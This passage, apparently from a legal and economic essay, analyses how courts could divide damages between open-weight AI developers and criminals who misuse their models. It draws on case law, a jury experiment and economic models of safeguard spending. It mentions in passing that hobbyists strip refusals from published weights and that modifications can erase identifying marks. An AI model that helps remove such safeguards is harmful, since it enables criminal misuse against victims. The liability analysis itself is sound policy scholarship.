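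After release, a developer can take reports of flaws, publish corrected versions and watch public websites for dangerous copies. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how researchers can report a problem and when the company will treat their work as authorised. Such a policy is inexpensive and follows ordinary software practice, but criminals have no reason to install a corrected version.

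Developers can also build an identifying mark into the weights so investigators can recognise a copy under another name. This could help the haulage firm prove whose model the criminal used. But Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make current marks undetectable. They also reviewed what developers had published about the ten most-downloaded model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, and one described a test on a worsened copy. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or identifying marks, although a developer may have done more than it reported.

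### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both defended publication partly by arguing that similar models were already available. This argument concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. If that added harm is small, withholding the model significantly disadvantages lawful users and protects almost nobody.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for examining the argument. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises them: specify the threat, estimate the risk that exists without open models, examine existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

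Which precautions a developer could have taken depends heavily on what the release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow for at least two comparisons, one with the world as it stands and one with a more restricted release of the same model. The developer will prefer the first, since a new open-weight model usually resembles the last one. The haulage firm will prefer the second, because it claims that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers. A court needs both, the first to judge whether withholding the weights would have prevented anything and the second to judge what the developer gave up by publishing them. Kapoor and colleagues add that hosted models shouldn't be assumed safe, since their defences also fail.

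A well-known objection to judging each release against the last is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that makes a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. Each can truthfully say that it added very little, but by the tenth release the attack is 63% more likely to succeed than before the first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to slowly boiling a frog, and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first and measuring each increment against it. The total risk does not have to rise, however, because better defences can offset the added ability.

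The objection is sound as public policy, but it is harder to use against a single defendant. The tenth developer did not cause the first nine increases, and a judge may hesitate to hold it responsible for them. A regulator could set a ceiling for all developers, while a court deciding one case can mainly require that the developer looked at the trend as well as at its nearest rival. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of that kind, along with heavier testing for models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter testing for models well behind them.

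### A checklist of care

A court or auditor could ask a developer the following questions and judge the answers by what the developer knew and could reasonably have done when it published the model. Some precautions have to be taken early, such as filtering training data, which a developer can't do after it has trained the model.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Is there an agreed standard? |
|---|---|---|
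| Did the developer identify likely harms and misusers? | A dated risk assessment | General methods exist, but no required depth |
| Did it filter the training data where filtering was likely to work? | What the filter removed, and checks for errors | No |
| Did the published version refuse harmful requests? | Results for the type of harm that occurred | Tests are common, but there is no agreed pass mark |
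| Would the safeguards survive alteration? | Tests by people who did not build them | No, and researchers measure resistance in different ways |
| Did it test a worsened copy? | The attacker's assumed skill, tools and budget | No |
| Did it assess marginal risk? | The comparisons used, including earlier releases | No agreed baseline or tolerable level of risk |
| Did it consider hosting or staged release? | Reasons for the choice, and results that would have stopped publication | No |
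| Did it set out prohibited uses and known dangers? | The licence and the model's documentation | Standard texts exist, but their adequacy is disputed |
| Did it prepare for problems after release? | A reporting channel, corrected versions, checks for altered copies | Partly, for reporting flaws; not for tracking copies |

The lack of a standard for testing worsened copies is the most serious gap, because so much of the haulage firm's case depends on that test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the test as necessary for assessing the worst case, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate that case rigorously. Two competent experts could therefore both cite published research and still disagree about whether a developer had tried hard enough.

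There is also no settled way to decide how much testing is enough. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which considers the issue under EU law, calls for researchers to record both the burden of each test and how much it reveals, so that regulators can compare the two. Until researchers do this, a judge will have to rely on rough comparisons. A university laboratory cannot match OpenAI's testing budget, but it can compare its model with those already in circulation. If the model looks clearly more dangerous and the laboratory cannot afford further testing, it can still keep the weights private.

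## Choosing how to divide the damages

When a court holds both the misuser and the developer liable, rules differ on who bears the share that the misuser cannot pay. To compare them, suppose that a criminal uses a published model to break into a factory's control system and wreck $10 million of machinery. Because this is property damage, the factory avoids the economic-loss rule that complicates the haulage firm's claim. The factory sues the developer for negligence and wins. The jury assigns 80% of the fault to the misuser, who has only $100,000, 20% to the developer and none to the factory.

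### Five rules and two results

Under several liability, the developer pays its 20% share, which is $2 million. The misuser owes $8 million but can pay only $100,000, so the factory collects $2.1 million and bears the other $7.9 million.

Under joint and several liability, the factory can collect all $10 million from the developer. The developer then claims contribution from the misuser, recovers the $100,000, and bears the remaining $9.9 million.

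Some states compromise by making a party jointly liable only if its share of fault exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the misuser owes the whole loss but can still pay only $100,000, and the developer again pays $2 million. A developer would pay $5 million if the jury found it 50% at fault, but $9.9 million if the jury found it 51% at fault.

Another compromise is reallocation. The court assigns each party a separate share, then divides any amount that can't be collected among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Here the developer is the only remaining party, so it takes on the misuser's unpaid $7.9 million and pays $9.9 million in total.

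Residual liability, a rule known mainly from economic theory, produces the same figure, since the developer pays whatever the misuser cannot.

With one nearly penniless misuser, the developer's effective share is either 20% or 99% under each of the five rules. The effective share is the fraction of the loss the developer expects to bear after contribution and uncollectible debts.

The rules that lead to 99% still differ in practice. Under joint and several liability, the factory can sue the developer at once, and the developer then has to seek repayment from the misuser. Under residual liability, the factory might first have to prove that the misuser cannot pay, which is impossible if nobody knows who the misuser is. A residual liability rule should therefore treat an unidentified misuser as one who cannot pay. The rules also give different results if the misuser is rich. A misuser with $10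 million would pay all the damages under residual liability, while the developer would still bear its $2 million under the other two rules. But rich misusers will be rare, and insurance seldom covers what a misuser cannot pay, because most standard liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder causes on purpose.

### Adding a solvent host or a careless victim

Now suppose that the misuser ran the model on servers rented from a hosting company, which ignored clear signs of an attack. The jury puts 70% of the fault on the misuser, 20% on the developer and 10% on the host, which can pay. The misuser's unpaid share is now $6.9 million. Reallocation splits that amount two to one between the developer and the host, because the developer's fault is twice the host's. Including their own shares, the developer pays $6.6 million and the host pays $3.3 million. Although the jury judges the developer's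 conduct no less harshly, the developer's effective share falls from 99% to 66%.

| Rule | Developer bears, no host | Factory collects, no host | Developer bears, with host | Host bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2 million | $2.1 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Joint and several liability | $9.9 million | $10 million | $6.6 million, if contribution spreads the shortfall by fault | $3.3 million |
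| Joint liability only above 50% fault | $2 million | $2.1 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Reallocation | $9.9 million | $10 million | $6.6 million | $3.3 million |
| Residual liability | $9.9 million | $10 million | $8.9 million, if the host pays its own share first | $1 million |

The condition on joint and several liability matters because, if contribution covered only each party's own percentage, whoever the factory sued first would have to pay the misuser's share. The developer would pay $8.9 million if sued first, and the host would pay $7.9 million. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who collected such rules for a study of jurors, cite a 1983 California case that avoided this. The court divided an insolvent defendant's shortfall between the other two defendants by fault, so their shares rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Nguyen and colleagues found equal splits only where the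 law divides liability itself by head count, as a Texas statute does. Under that rule, the developer and the host would pay $4.95 million each.

If the 10% of fault belongs to the factory, for neglecting its own security, rather than to a host, reallocation and joint and several liability no longer give the same result. Under reallocation statutes modelled on the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a victim who was partly at fault absorbs some of the shortfall, so the developer would pay $6.6 million and the factory would go without $3.3 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer would pay $8.9 million and the factory would lose only its own $1 million share.

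### Paying for a crime one should have guarded against

The Third Restatement's volume on apportionment, published in 2000, leaves each state to choose among five schemes. Under an exception in Section 14, a party that is liable because it failed to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The developer in the factory case would therefore owe $9.9 million, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

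Whether the section applies depends on how specific the risk was. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) discusses the Restatement's example of a driver who deliberately rams another car, whose faulty airbag fails to open. The carmaker is liable only for its own share, because the general risk of a crash, not the risk of an attack, made its conduct careless.

An open-weight developer will argue that it is like the carmaker because it released a general tool and owed the factory no special protection. The factory will reply that publishing the model was careless only because criminals would use it for break-ins. That reply is strong if the developer failed to test how well the model could hack, but weaker if the fault was broader, such as poor documentation. A plaintiff in a state that follows § 14 should therefore describe the developer's carelessness as narrowly as the evidence allows.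 The same argument helps the plaintiff defeat the defence of superseding cause.

The haulage firm may fall outside this scheme. Bublick explains that the Restatement sets apart negligence claims for purely economic loss because special policy considerations may make its usual apportionment rules unsuitable. A court that let the firm sue would have less guidance on how to divide the damages.

### Two lines of security cases

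Judges have argued about the criminal's share of the damages mostly in suits against landlords, hotels and bars that failed to prevent an assault. Even before the Restatement adopted § 14, some courts had refused to let the careless party use the attacker's fault to reduce its own liability.

In 1993, a psychiatric patient severely beat Emma Turner, a nurse at a Nashville hospital. Earlier that day, the psychiatrist Harold Jordan had described the patient in writing as combative and dangerous, but had only recommended letting him sign himself out. The trial judge told the jurors to compare the patient's fault with Jordan's. They assigned 100% of the fault to Jordan and awarded about $1.2 million.

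The Tennessee Supreme Court upheld the award in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997) but ruled that the jurors should not have compared the defendant's negligence with the intentional act. Under the ruling, a defendant that carelessly creates the risk of an intentional act cannot cite that act to reduce what it owes. The court reasoned that comparing the two would weaken the incentive to take care, and that negligence and deliberate harm differ in kind as well as degree. The ruling goes further than § 14, which lets the jury divide the fault but makes the careless party liable for both shares.

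The Tennessee court drew on *Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation Associates* (1994), a Louisiana case in which an intruder raped a tenant. According to Open Casebook's summary, she claimed that the managers knew of other rapes and attempted rapes at the complex in the previous year but failed to provide adequate security. Louisiana's Supreme Court refused to divide fault between the complex and the rapist. It expected juries to put most or all of the blame on the rapist, leaving the victim to collect very little.

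California took the opposite view in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991). A gunman attacked a man in a bar's badly lit parking lot, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the gunman, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. A California statute makes liability several for non-economic loss, such as pain, but leaves it joint for economic loss, such as medical bills. The bar therefore paid 20% of the $250,000 in non-economic damages and 95% of the $122,500 in economic damages, or $166,375 in all. The victim wanted the bar to pay 95% of both, but the Court of Appeal thought it absurd that the bar's share of the non-economic loss should rise from 20% to 95% merely because the other wrongdoer had acted on purpose.

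California's rule would not help the developer in the factory case, because wrecked machinery is economic loss. If the victim were an injured worker and half of the $10 million were for pain and suffering, the developer would owe $6 million.

The hypothetical 80/20 split matches a real one in *Café Moda, LLC v. Palma* (2012). One customer repeatedly stabbed another at a Nevada café, and the jury assigned 80% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the café. The trial judge held each of them liable for the full damages. The Nevada Supreme Court reduced the café's liability to 20% and left the attacker liable for the full amount. The court, too, considered it unreasonable for a careless defendant's liability to depend on someone else's state of mind.

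Bublick's best answer changes the airbag example slightly. If the car had slid on ice into a tree, nobody else would have been at fault and the carmaker would have paid for the entire injury. Under several liability, an attacker's involvement reduces what the carmaker owes, even though its mistake and the injury are the same. Likewise, if the developer's model had wrecked the machinery through a flaw of its own, with nobody else at fault, the developer would owe $10 million, but it owes $2 million when a criminal is involved.

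The objection applies to several liability in general, since a second careless company would also have reduced what the defendant owed. But deliberate crime makes the problem worse, because the criminal's share is usually the largest and the hardest to collect. The California and Nevada courts were mainly concerned about charging a defendant for more than its fault, while Tennessee's was concerned about an innocent victim going unpaid. Neither result is absurd, because the courts made different choices about who should bear the risk that a criminal has no money.

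Jordan could have restrained or transferred the patient, and a motel can change its locks, but an open-weight developer had comparable control only before it published the weights. Developers can use this difference to argue that the security cases should not be extended to them. A court might agree if it thinks those cases depend on control over the attacker, but it has less reason to if it thinks they depend on carelessly creating a risk.

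### How much the jury's percentage matters

Under several liability, what a developer owes depends on a percentage that juries set without any agreed measure. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), an Indianapolis motel owner had hired a maintenance man without asking about his criminal record and given him a master keycard. The man quit after two days and kept the card, which still worked. About a month after he was hired, he robbed and murdered a guest. The jury valued the loss at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, 2% to the owner and 1% to the guest, so the owner owed the guest's estate $41,400.

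The estate asked the Indiana Supreme Court to adopt § 14. The court refused because Indiana's statute counts intentional acts as fault and has replaced joint and several liability. Indiana also does not allow contribution, so the owner could not have recovered anything from the murderer. But the court upheld the trial judge's order for a new trial on the percentages and said that a jury may sometimes blame a careless owner more than the criminal.

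Some juries assign most of the fault to an organization rather than to the people who committed the violence. In an Arizona case that Bublick describes, a jury put 75% of the fault for a murder on the city of Phoenix, whose emergency operator had given a domestic violence call too low a priority, and 25% on the killer. In a Georgia case over an attack on a man named Martin, jurors assigned 92% of a $35 million verdict to the amusement company Six Flags and 2% to each of four attackers, according to FMG Law.

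If the factory's jury chose 2%, the developer would pay $200,000 under several liability. If it chose 92%, the developer would pay $9.2 million. Under § 14 or joint and several liability, the developer would bear $9.9 million whichever percentage the jury chose. Several liability is therefore cheaper for developers on average, but the amount they would owe is much harder to predict, which matters to a company trying to insure a release.

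Bublick objects that jurors receive no standard for comparing carelessness with malice and need not give reasons, so appeal judges have little to review. The California court thought jurors could make this comparison, since they already compare negligent defendants with strictly liable ones. The range of verdicts supports Bublick's objection, though the facts differed and some of these defendants were much more careless than others.

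### Criminals whom nobody has identified

The police in the haulage case have only a false name, but in some states the jury can still assign most of the fault to that unknown person. The Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 2323. Comparative fault* requires courts to determine the percentage of fault for everyone who contributed to a loss, including people who are insolvent or whose identity nobody can reasonably discover.

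Georgia's Supreme Court allowed the same thing in *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012). Unknown criminals had attacked a motel guest, who sued only the motel. *Georgia Supreme Court Upholds Apportionment Statute* (Choy and Daly, 2012) explains that the motel then named the attackers as nonparties at fault. Georgia's statute, quoted in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The Supreme Court of Georgia Sheds New Light on Apportionment of Damages*, rules out both joint liability and contribution. The guest therefore could not collect from the motel any damages the jury assigned to the attackers.

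An absent criminal has no lawyer to argue for a lower percentage, so the victim has to do it. In the factory case, the company's lawyer would have to play down the guilt of the person who wrecked its machinery. Defendants also gain by naming more absent parties. Six Flags won a ruling that two more of Martin's attackers belonged on the verdict form. An open-weight developer could likewise name the hobbyist who stripped the safeguards, and perhaps whoever reposted the altered copy. Their shares of fault would probably come partly out of the criminal's percentage, but any part that came out of the developer's would reduce what the victim could collect.

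Section 14 removes most of this advantage for the criminal's share, because the developer is liable for that share whether or not anyone finds the criminal. The hobbyist's share is more difficult. Stripping out the refusals and posting the modified model may be reckless without being an intentional wrong against the factory, and § 14 covers only the intentional wrongdoer's share. A statute meant to compensate victims fully should therefore mention people who modify models separately.

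### How American states divide losses

American states divide damages differently, and their rules change often. Louisiana's legislature rewrote its code in 1996 to limit most wrongdoers' liability to their own percentage of fault. A state appeal court confirmed in *Turner v. Shop Rite, Inc.* (2014), a case about a beating outside a casino, that this change had displaced *Veazey*. Since January 2026, a Louisiana victim who is at least 51% at fault recovers nothing, but a victim's carelessness does not reduce a claim against an intentional wrongdoer. Nevada adopted several liability in 1973, went back to joint liability in 1979 and returned to several liability in 1987, with exceptions. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 in 1998 that careless defendants could shift fault to intentional ones, but Bublick notes that the legislature soon overrode the decision.

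Other states use intermediate rules. Connecticut and Oregon reallocate uncollectible shares in proportion to fault, although Oregon exempts some defendants. Pennsylvania makes a defendant jointly liable if its share of fault is at least 60%. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two shares because employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, and the total of 64% made the employer jointly liable. A court would not normally add a downloader's fault to a developer's, since the downloader does not work for the developer.

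California still follows *Weidenfeller*. According to Severson's *Nigel B. v. Burbank Unified School Dist.* (2023), a law firm's summary of a later decision, the court held that a trial judge must have the jury divide fault if either the careless or the intentional defendant asks.

States also make exceptions for particular dangers. Nevada and Oregon generally limit careless defendants to their own shares but keep joint and several liability for some toxic spills. A legislature could likewise keep several liability for ordinary software and choose a stricter rule for models with specified dangerous abilities. It would then have to define those abilities, which is as hard here as under strict liability.

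### Whether jurors adjust fault to fit the rule

Any rule with a threshold gives jurors a reason to adjust their findings to get the result they want. A juror who wants the factory paid could raise the developer's fault from 50% to 51%. Under joint and several liability, even 1% would be enough. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people behave this way and how they assign blame they would like to place on the AI system itself.

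Each of 199 Americans recruited online received two of four invented stories, which produced 398 records. The stories concerned a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how percentages of fault turn into money, and a calculator showed them the result as they made a final division. About a third of participants saw only rules without thresholds. The others learned one rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability or a version that applies at 51% fault.

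In the first phase, 36% of the participants who passed the researchers' checks blamed the AI system in at least one story. When they could no longer blame it, they often moved some of that blame to people other than the deployer. The victim, the user or both received some of it in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI.

That 73% overstates the shift. Suppose a juror gives the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Once the AI is removed, a juror who scales up the other shares proportionally gives them about 12%, 47% and 41%. The victim and the user both have higher percentages, but the juror's view of the three has not changed. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only shifts beyond this scaling, the proportion fell to 27%. That is still enough to matter under several liability, because when blame moves to a user with no money, nobody pays that share of the damages.

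Learning the rule changed few findings. Only 10 of 258 records (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among people who had not learned of one. The most reassuring result is for joint and several liability, where participants raised the deployer's fault in only two of the 58 records that had put it at zero before they learned the rule. The estimated shift towards the victim was larger under the 51% threshold, at 6.8 percentage points, but the uncertainty range included no effect. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, although the story included no such assurance.

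Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could adopt joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. Their experiment gives this some support, but the participants decided alone, about invented people, and did not know who could pay. A 2012 study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, gives more reason for concern. It compared states that bar victims who are mostly at fault from recovering damages with states that do not. Juries in states with the bar were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50%. The comparison cannot prove that the bar caused the difference, but the difference is what one would expect if jurors were adjusting fault so that victims could recover damages.

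The experiment also differs from open-weight misuse. All four stories involved carelessness, and none included a criminal who deliberately misused a model, a hobbyist who altered one or a developer that had published its weights. Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and the deployer as one party, reasoning that two companies can settle their shares by contract, but an open-weight developer usually has no such contract with the people who run its model. The closest evidence on the split between a deliberate criminal and a careless supplier is still the security verdicts, in which juries have assigned the careless party anywhere from 2% to 100% of the fault.

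## Predicting how much a developer spends on misuse resistance

A developer sets its safeguard budget long before a jury divides the damages, so it must act on the share it expects to bear. A developer that expects to bear 99% of the losses from misuse has more reason to spend on safeguards than one that expects to bear 20%, and economists have models that predict how much more it will spend. Most of these models describe waste dumps, guns or online marketplaces, so some of their assumptions don't hold for open weights, which anyone can download for free.

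### From the Hand formula to a safeguard budget

Judge Learned Hand set out negligence law's best-known economic test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under this test, an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL. If keeping an attendant aboard costs $100 and avoids a 1% chance of losing a $25,000 barge, the owner should pay for one, because the expected saving is $250.

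Developers can spend more or less on safeguards, so the useful comparison is between each extra dollar spent and the expected loss it avoids. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) writes x for the cost of care and p(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L, where L is the loss if an accident happens. This total is lowest when one more dollar of care reduces the expected loss by one dollar. A developer that bears only a fraction s of the loss will minimise x + s·p(x)L, so it will spend less on care.

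Suppose a developer can choose among four levels of misuse resistance for a model it plans to publish. The invented figures below are in millions of dollars a year. The remaining harm includes harm that people do with altered copies. Each of the last three columns adds the cost of the safeguards to the developer's share of the remaining harm, using the effective shares from the factory case.

| Safeguards | Cost | Remaining harm | Society's total | Developer's total at 20% | At 66% | At 99% |
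|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 66 | 99 |
| Basic | 10 | 60 | 70 | 22 | 49.6 | 69.4 |
| Strong | 30 | 30 | 60 | 36 | 49.8 | 59.7 |
| Maximum | 55 | 20 | 75 | 59 | 68.2 | 74.8 |

Strong safeguards are best for society, with a total cost of $60 million. An expert witness who compared maximum safeguards with none would find that spending $55 million avoids $80 million of harm, and might call the developer careless for stopping at strong safeguards. That would misapply the Hand formula, because moving from strong to maximum safeguards costs another $25 million and avoids only another $10 million of harm.

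### What each share of the loss buys

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the safeguard level with the lowest figure in its column. It buys no safeguards at a share of 20%, basic ones at 66%, and strong ones at 99%. At 66%, the figure for basic safeguards is only $200,000 lower than the figure for strong ones.

Basic safeguards prevent $40 million of harm for $10 million, so they are worth buying once the developer bears more than 25% of the loss. Moving from basic to strong safeguards prevents another $30 million of harm for $20 million, which is worthwhile only if the developer's share exceeds 67%. Maximum safeguards would not be worth buying even at a 100% share. In the factory case, a solvent host reduced the developer's share from 99% to 66%. The same reduction here would lead the developer to choose basic safeguards over strong ones, even though strong ones would still prevent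 just as much harm.

Now suppose that under a negligence rule, courts require strong safeguards, and a developer that falls short must pay its share of all the remaining harm. Compliance costs $30 million and ends the liability. A developer with a 20% share would rather buy no safeguards and expect to pay $20 million. With a 66% share, the cheapest way to break the rule costs $49.6 million, and with a 99% share it costs $69.4 million, so the developer complies in both cases. Compliance becomes the cheapest option when the share rises above one third. At exactly one third, basic safeguards cost $10 million plus a third of the $60 million in remaining harm, which equals the $30 million cost of compliance.

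Under negligence, a developer pays damages only if it was careless. The division of damages still affects how careful it is, because the division determines how much it would pay for being careless. A developer that would bear only 20% of the loss has less reason to be careful than one that would bear all of it. A legislature that adopts a demanding standard of care along with several liability may therefore get very little care.

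The division matters even more if courts are strict about causation. A court might charge the developer only for the harm that strong safeguards would have prevented, which is $70 million if it bought none and $30 million if it bought basic ones. The developer then complies only if its share of liability exceeds 67%. At 66%, it would buy basic safeguards and expect to pay $19.8 million in damages, for a total of $29.8 million.

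These shares apply only if every victim sues and can prove whose model the criminal used. If half of the victims fail to do so, a 99% share is effectively 49.5%, and a strictly liable developer drops from strong safeguards to basic ones. Under the simpler version of negligence, the developer would still comply, because 49.5% is above the threshold of one third. Shavell explains that negligence gives the stronger incentive because proper care removes liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Negligence is also cheaper for a careful developer. At a 99% share, both rules produce strong safeguards, but the developer pays $30 million under negligence and $59.7 million under strict liability, which could affect whether it releases the model at all.

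### When several parties cause the harm

Landes and Posner (1980) argued in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* that the common law's old refusal to allow contribution did not distort incentives under negligence. If everyone else is careful, a party would face the whole loss if it were careless, so it takes care too.

Several liability weakens that incentive, as Kornhauser and Revesz show with two firms that dump waste at the same site. Suppose both firms can pay and one of them meets the standard of care. Under joint and several liability, the other firm would pay for all the extra damage its carelessness caused, so it has reason to meet the standard too. Under several liability, it would pay only in proportion to its waste. The law attributes the rest of the damage to the careful firm, which owes nothing, so the victim bears it and the careless firm dumps too much. Under strict liability,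 both ways of dividing the damages produce too little care. Damage in this model rises faster than the amount of waste, so some of the extra damage from one firm's waste adds to the other firm's bill. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) had earlier found, in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, that several of the apportionment rules that common-law courts used were inefficient.

In the version of the model closest to deliberate misuse, one firm has no money, so liability doesn't influence it and it dumps as much as it likes. If the other firm has ample money, joint and several liability makes it bear the full cost of its own decisions, and it dumps less than would be ideal if the law could restrain both firms. For a developer, criminals whom the law cannot deter are therefore a reason to add more safeguards, but several liability doesn't give the developer that incentive.

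According to the survey *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, one argument for joint liability is that one wrongdoer can serve as the other's insurer, but that wrongdoer may run out of money too. Suppose a small laboratory has $50 million, the misuse of its model is a steady stream of thefts, and juries put 40% of the fault on the laboratory. Under several liability, it would lose $40 million with no safeguards but $34 million with basic ones, so it would buy them. Under joint and several liability, it would owe $99 million with no safeguards, $59.4 million with basic ones and $29.7 million with strong ones. After paying for any safeguards, it would not have enough left to cover what it owed. It would lose all its money in each case, so it would have no financial reason to buy safeguards.

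Kornhauser and Revesz call this a domino effect, because one party's insolvency leads the other to behave as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that the better rule depends on how much money the defendants have. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the paper on the jury experiment, Nguyen and colleagues predict that joint and several liability will lead AI companies "across all sizes" to invest more in preventing and insuring against harm. The prediction is plausible for large companies, but the domino effect makes it doubtful for small ones.

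### Liability for what customers do

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented, as it sometimes does with accountants whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman would impose this liability if ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct at reasonable cost, and reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have. Developers fit the condition about deterrence, since criminals who hide behind false names are hard to deter. They fit the reliability condition much less well, because a criminal who finds one model hard to misuse can download another.

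The most relevant economic model for the haulage case comes from Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), written while shooting victims were suing gunmakers. In the model, competing manufacturers sell a product that may injure a third party. The manufacturer can make the product safer, the user can handle it more carefully, and buyers can see how safe it is before they pay.

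If users can pay for all the harm they do, the law should hold only the users liable. They will then be careful and pay extra for safer products, which reduce the damages they expect to owe. Manufacturers will meet that demand without being liable themselves.

If users cannot pay for all the harm they cause, the best strict liability rule is residual liability. The user pays for the harm up to the limit of their wealth, and the manufacturer pays the rest. The user is less careful than a richer user would be, but has more reason to be careful than if the manufacturer paid for everything. The manufacturer chooses the right level of safety because it and the user together bear the whole loss. Hay and Spier extend the result to rich users who will probably escape liability, and to intentional crimes, since even a criminal can limit unnecessary damage or look for honest work. In the safeguard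 example, residual liability gives the developer a 99% share if the misuser has almost nothing, so the developer buys strong safeguards.

Residual liability can fail when some users are much more dangerous than others. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Harmless buyers make up 99% of the market and value it at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01, and each causes $300 of harm. If only users are liable, the product sells for $10 and everyone buys it. Under residual liability, the manufacturer has to add the average harm of $3 to the price. The resulting $13 is one cent more than the harmless buyers will pay, so they leave, and the price rises to $310 for the dangerous buyers. For every hundred potential buyers, the gain to society falls from about $296 to one cent.

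The failure depends on which buyers stop buying when the price rises. If the dangerous buyers are more sensitive to price, they stop first, and residual liability works better than holding only users liable. If they are less sensitive, as a thief who expects a large haul may be, it can work better or worse. Courts could correct for this by charging the manufacturer less than the full shortfall, but they would need to know a lot about the buyers. Residual liability can also distort safety when buyers differ in wealth. Solvent buyers then choose safer products than they should, because the ordinary product's price includes the cost of harm by buyers who cannot pay.

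Published weights are free, so a liable developer cannot gradually drive harmless users away by raising the price. It can only absorb the cost, recover it from something else it sells, or withhold the weights from everyone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that charges other companies for access to its AI, and finds that making the provider liable for accidents changes nobody's safety investment or profits, because the provider raises its fees to cover the liability. This result applies less well to free weights, because the developer has no fee to raise.

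Hay and Spier's reason for leaving solvent users solely liable is that these users demand safety because they might have to pay for the harm. This reason is also weaker for open weights. A company that downloads a model to answer customers' questions will never be liable for a stranger's burglaries, so it gains nothing from a model that refuses to help burglars and may find the refusals a nuisance. Criminals want a model without them. Even if all the developer's lawful users are solvent and careful, they may therefore give it no reason to invest in misuse resistance.

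Hay and Spier also consider other policies. A tax on the product could reflect the harm it does but would not reward a manufacturer for a safer design. A negligence rule or direct regulation could encourage safer designs, although manufacturers usually know more than regulators about what is feasible. The model leaves out legal costs, and Hay and Spier say they do not know where the chain of liable companies should end. They ask whether the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing should have been able to recover damages from the companies that supplied the diesel fuel and the rented truck as well as from the fertiliser maker.

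### Platforms and AI operators

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) analyses online platforms. Like companies that run AI models for customers, these platforms can block harmful users. In the paper's model, safe and harmful firms pay the platform a fee for each contact with its users, and the platform can pay for audits to identify the harmful firms. If it blocks a harmful firm, it loses the fee but avoids the damages it expects to pay for that firm. Without liability, it therefore has no reason to block any firm that pays.

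The platform does not need to be liable if the harmful firms can pay for all the harm they cause. If they cannot, liability leads the platform to raise its fee, which may drive them away, and to audit more if they stay. But Hua and Spier find that the best level of platform liability may be lower than the harm the firms leave unpaid, because a platform that bore all of it might audit too much. This is a reason for caution about making a host pay a misuser's entire share, but Spier and Van Loo (2025) consider the economic argument for platform immunity unsound, partly because so many bad actors are judgment-proof.

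*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models AI directly, but it deals with errors rather than misuse. In its model, a professional, such as an architect, decides whether to use an AI system for a project that could injure other people. The professional can pay to check the output, and the developer can pay to make it more accurate. Unlike the buyers in Hay and Spier's model, the professional cannot see how much the developer has spent.

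When the professional alone is liable, he or she has the right incentives to check the output and avoid bad projects. But the developer then has no reason to spend on accuracy, because it pays no damages and buyers cannot see the improvement. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that leaving the professional liable is worthwhile only if it leads to checking, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

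A criminal who wants the harm to happen will not check the output to prevent it, so De Chiara and colleagues' reason for holding only the user liable does not apply to deliberate misuse. Their result on the developer's spending is also harder to apply, because it concerns accuracy rather than misuse resistance. A more accurate model makes fewer dangerous mistakes when an architect uses it, but it also writes better attack code for a thief.

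### When modifiers undo the safeguards

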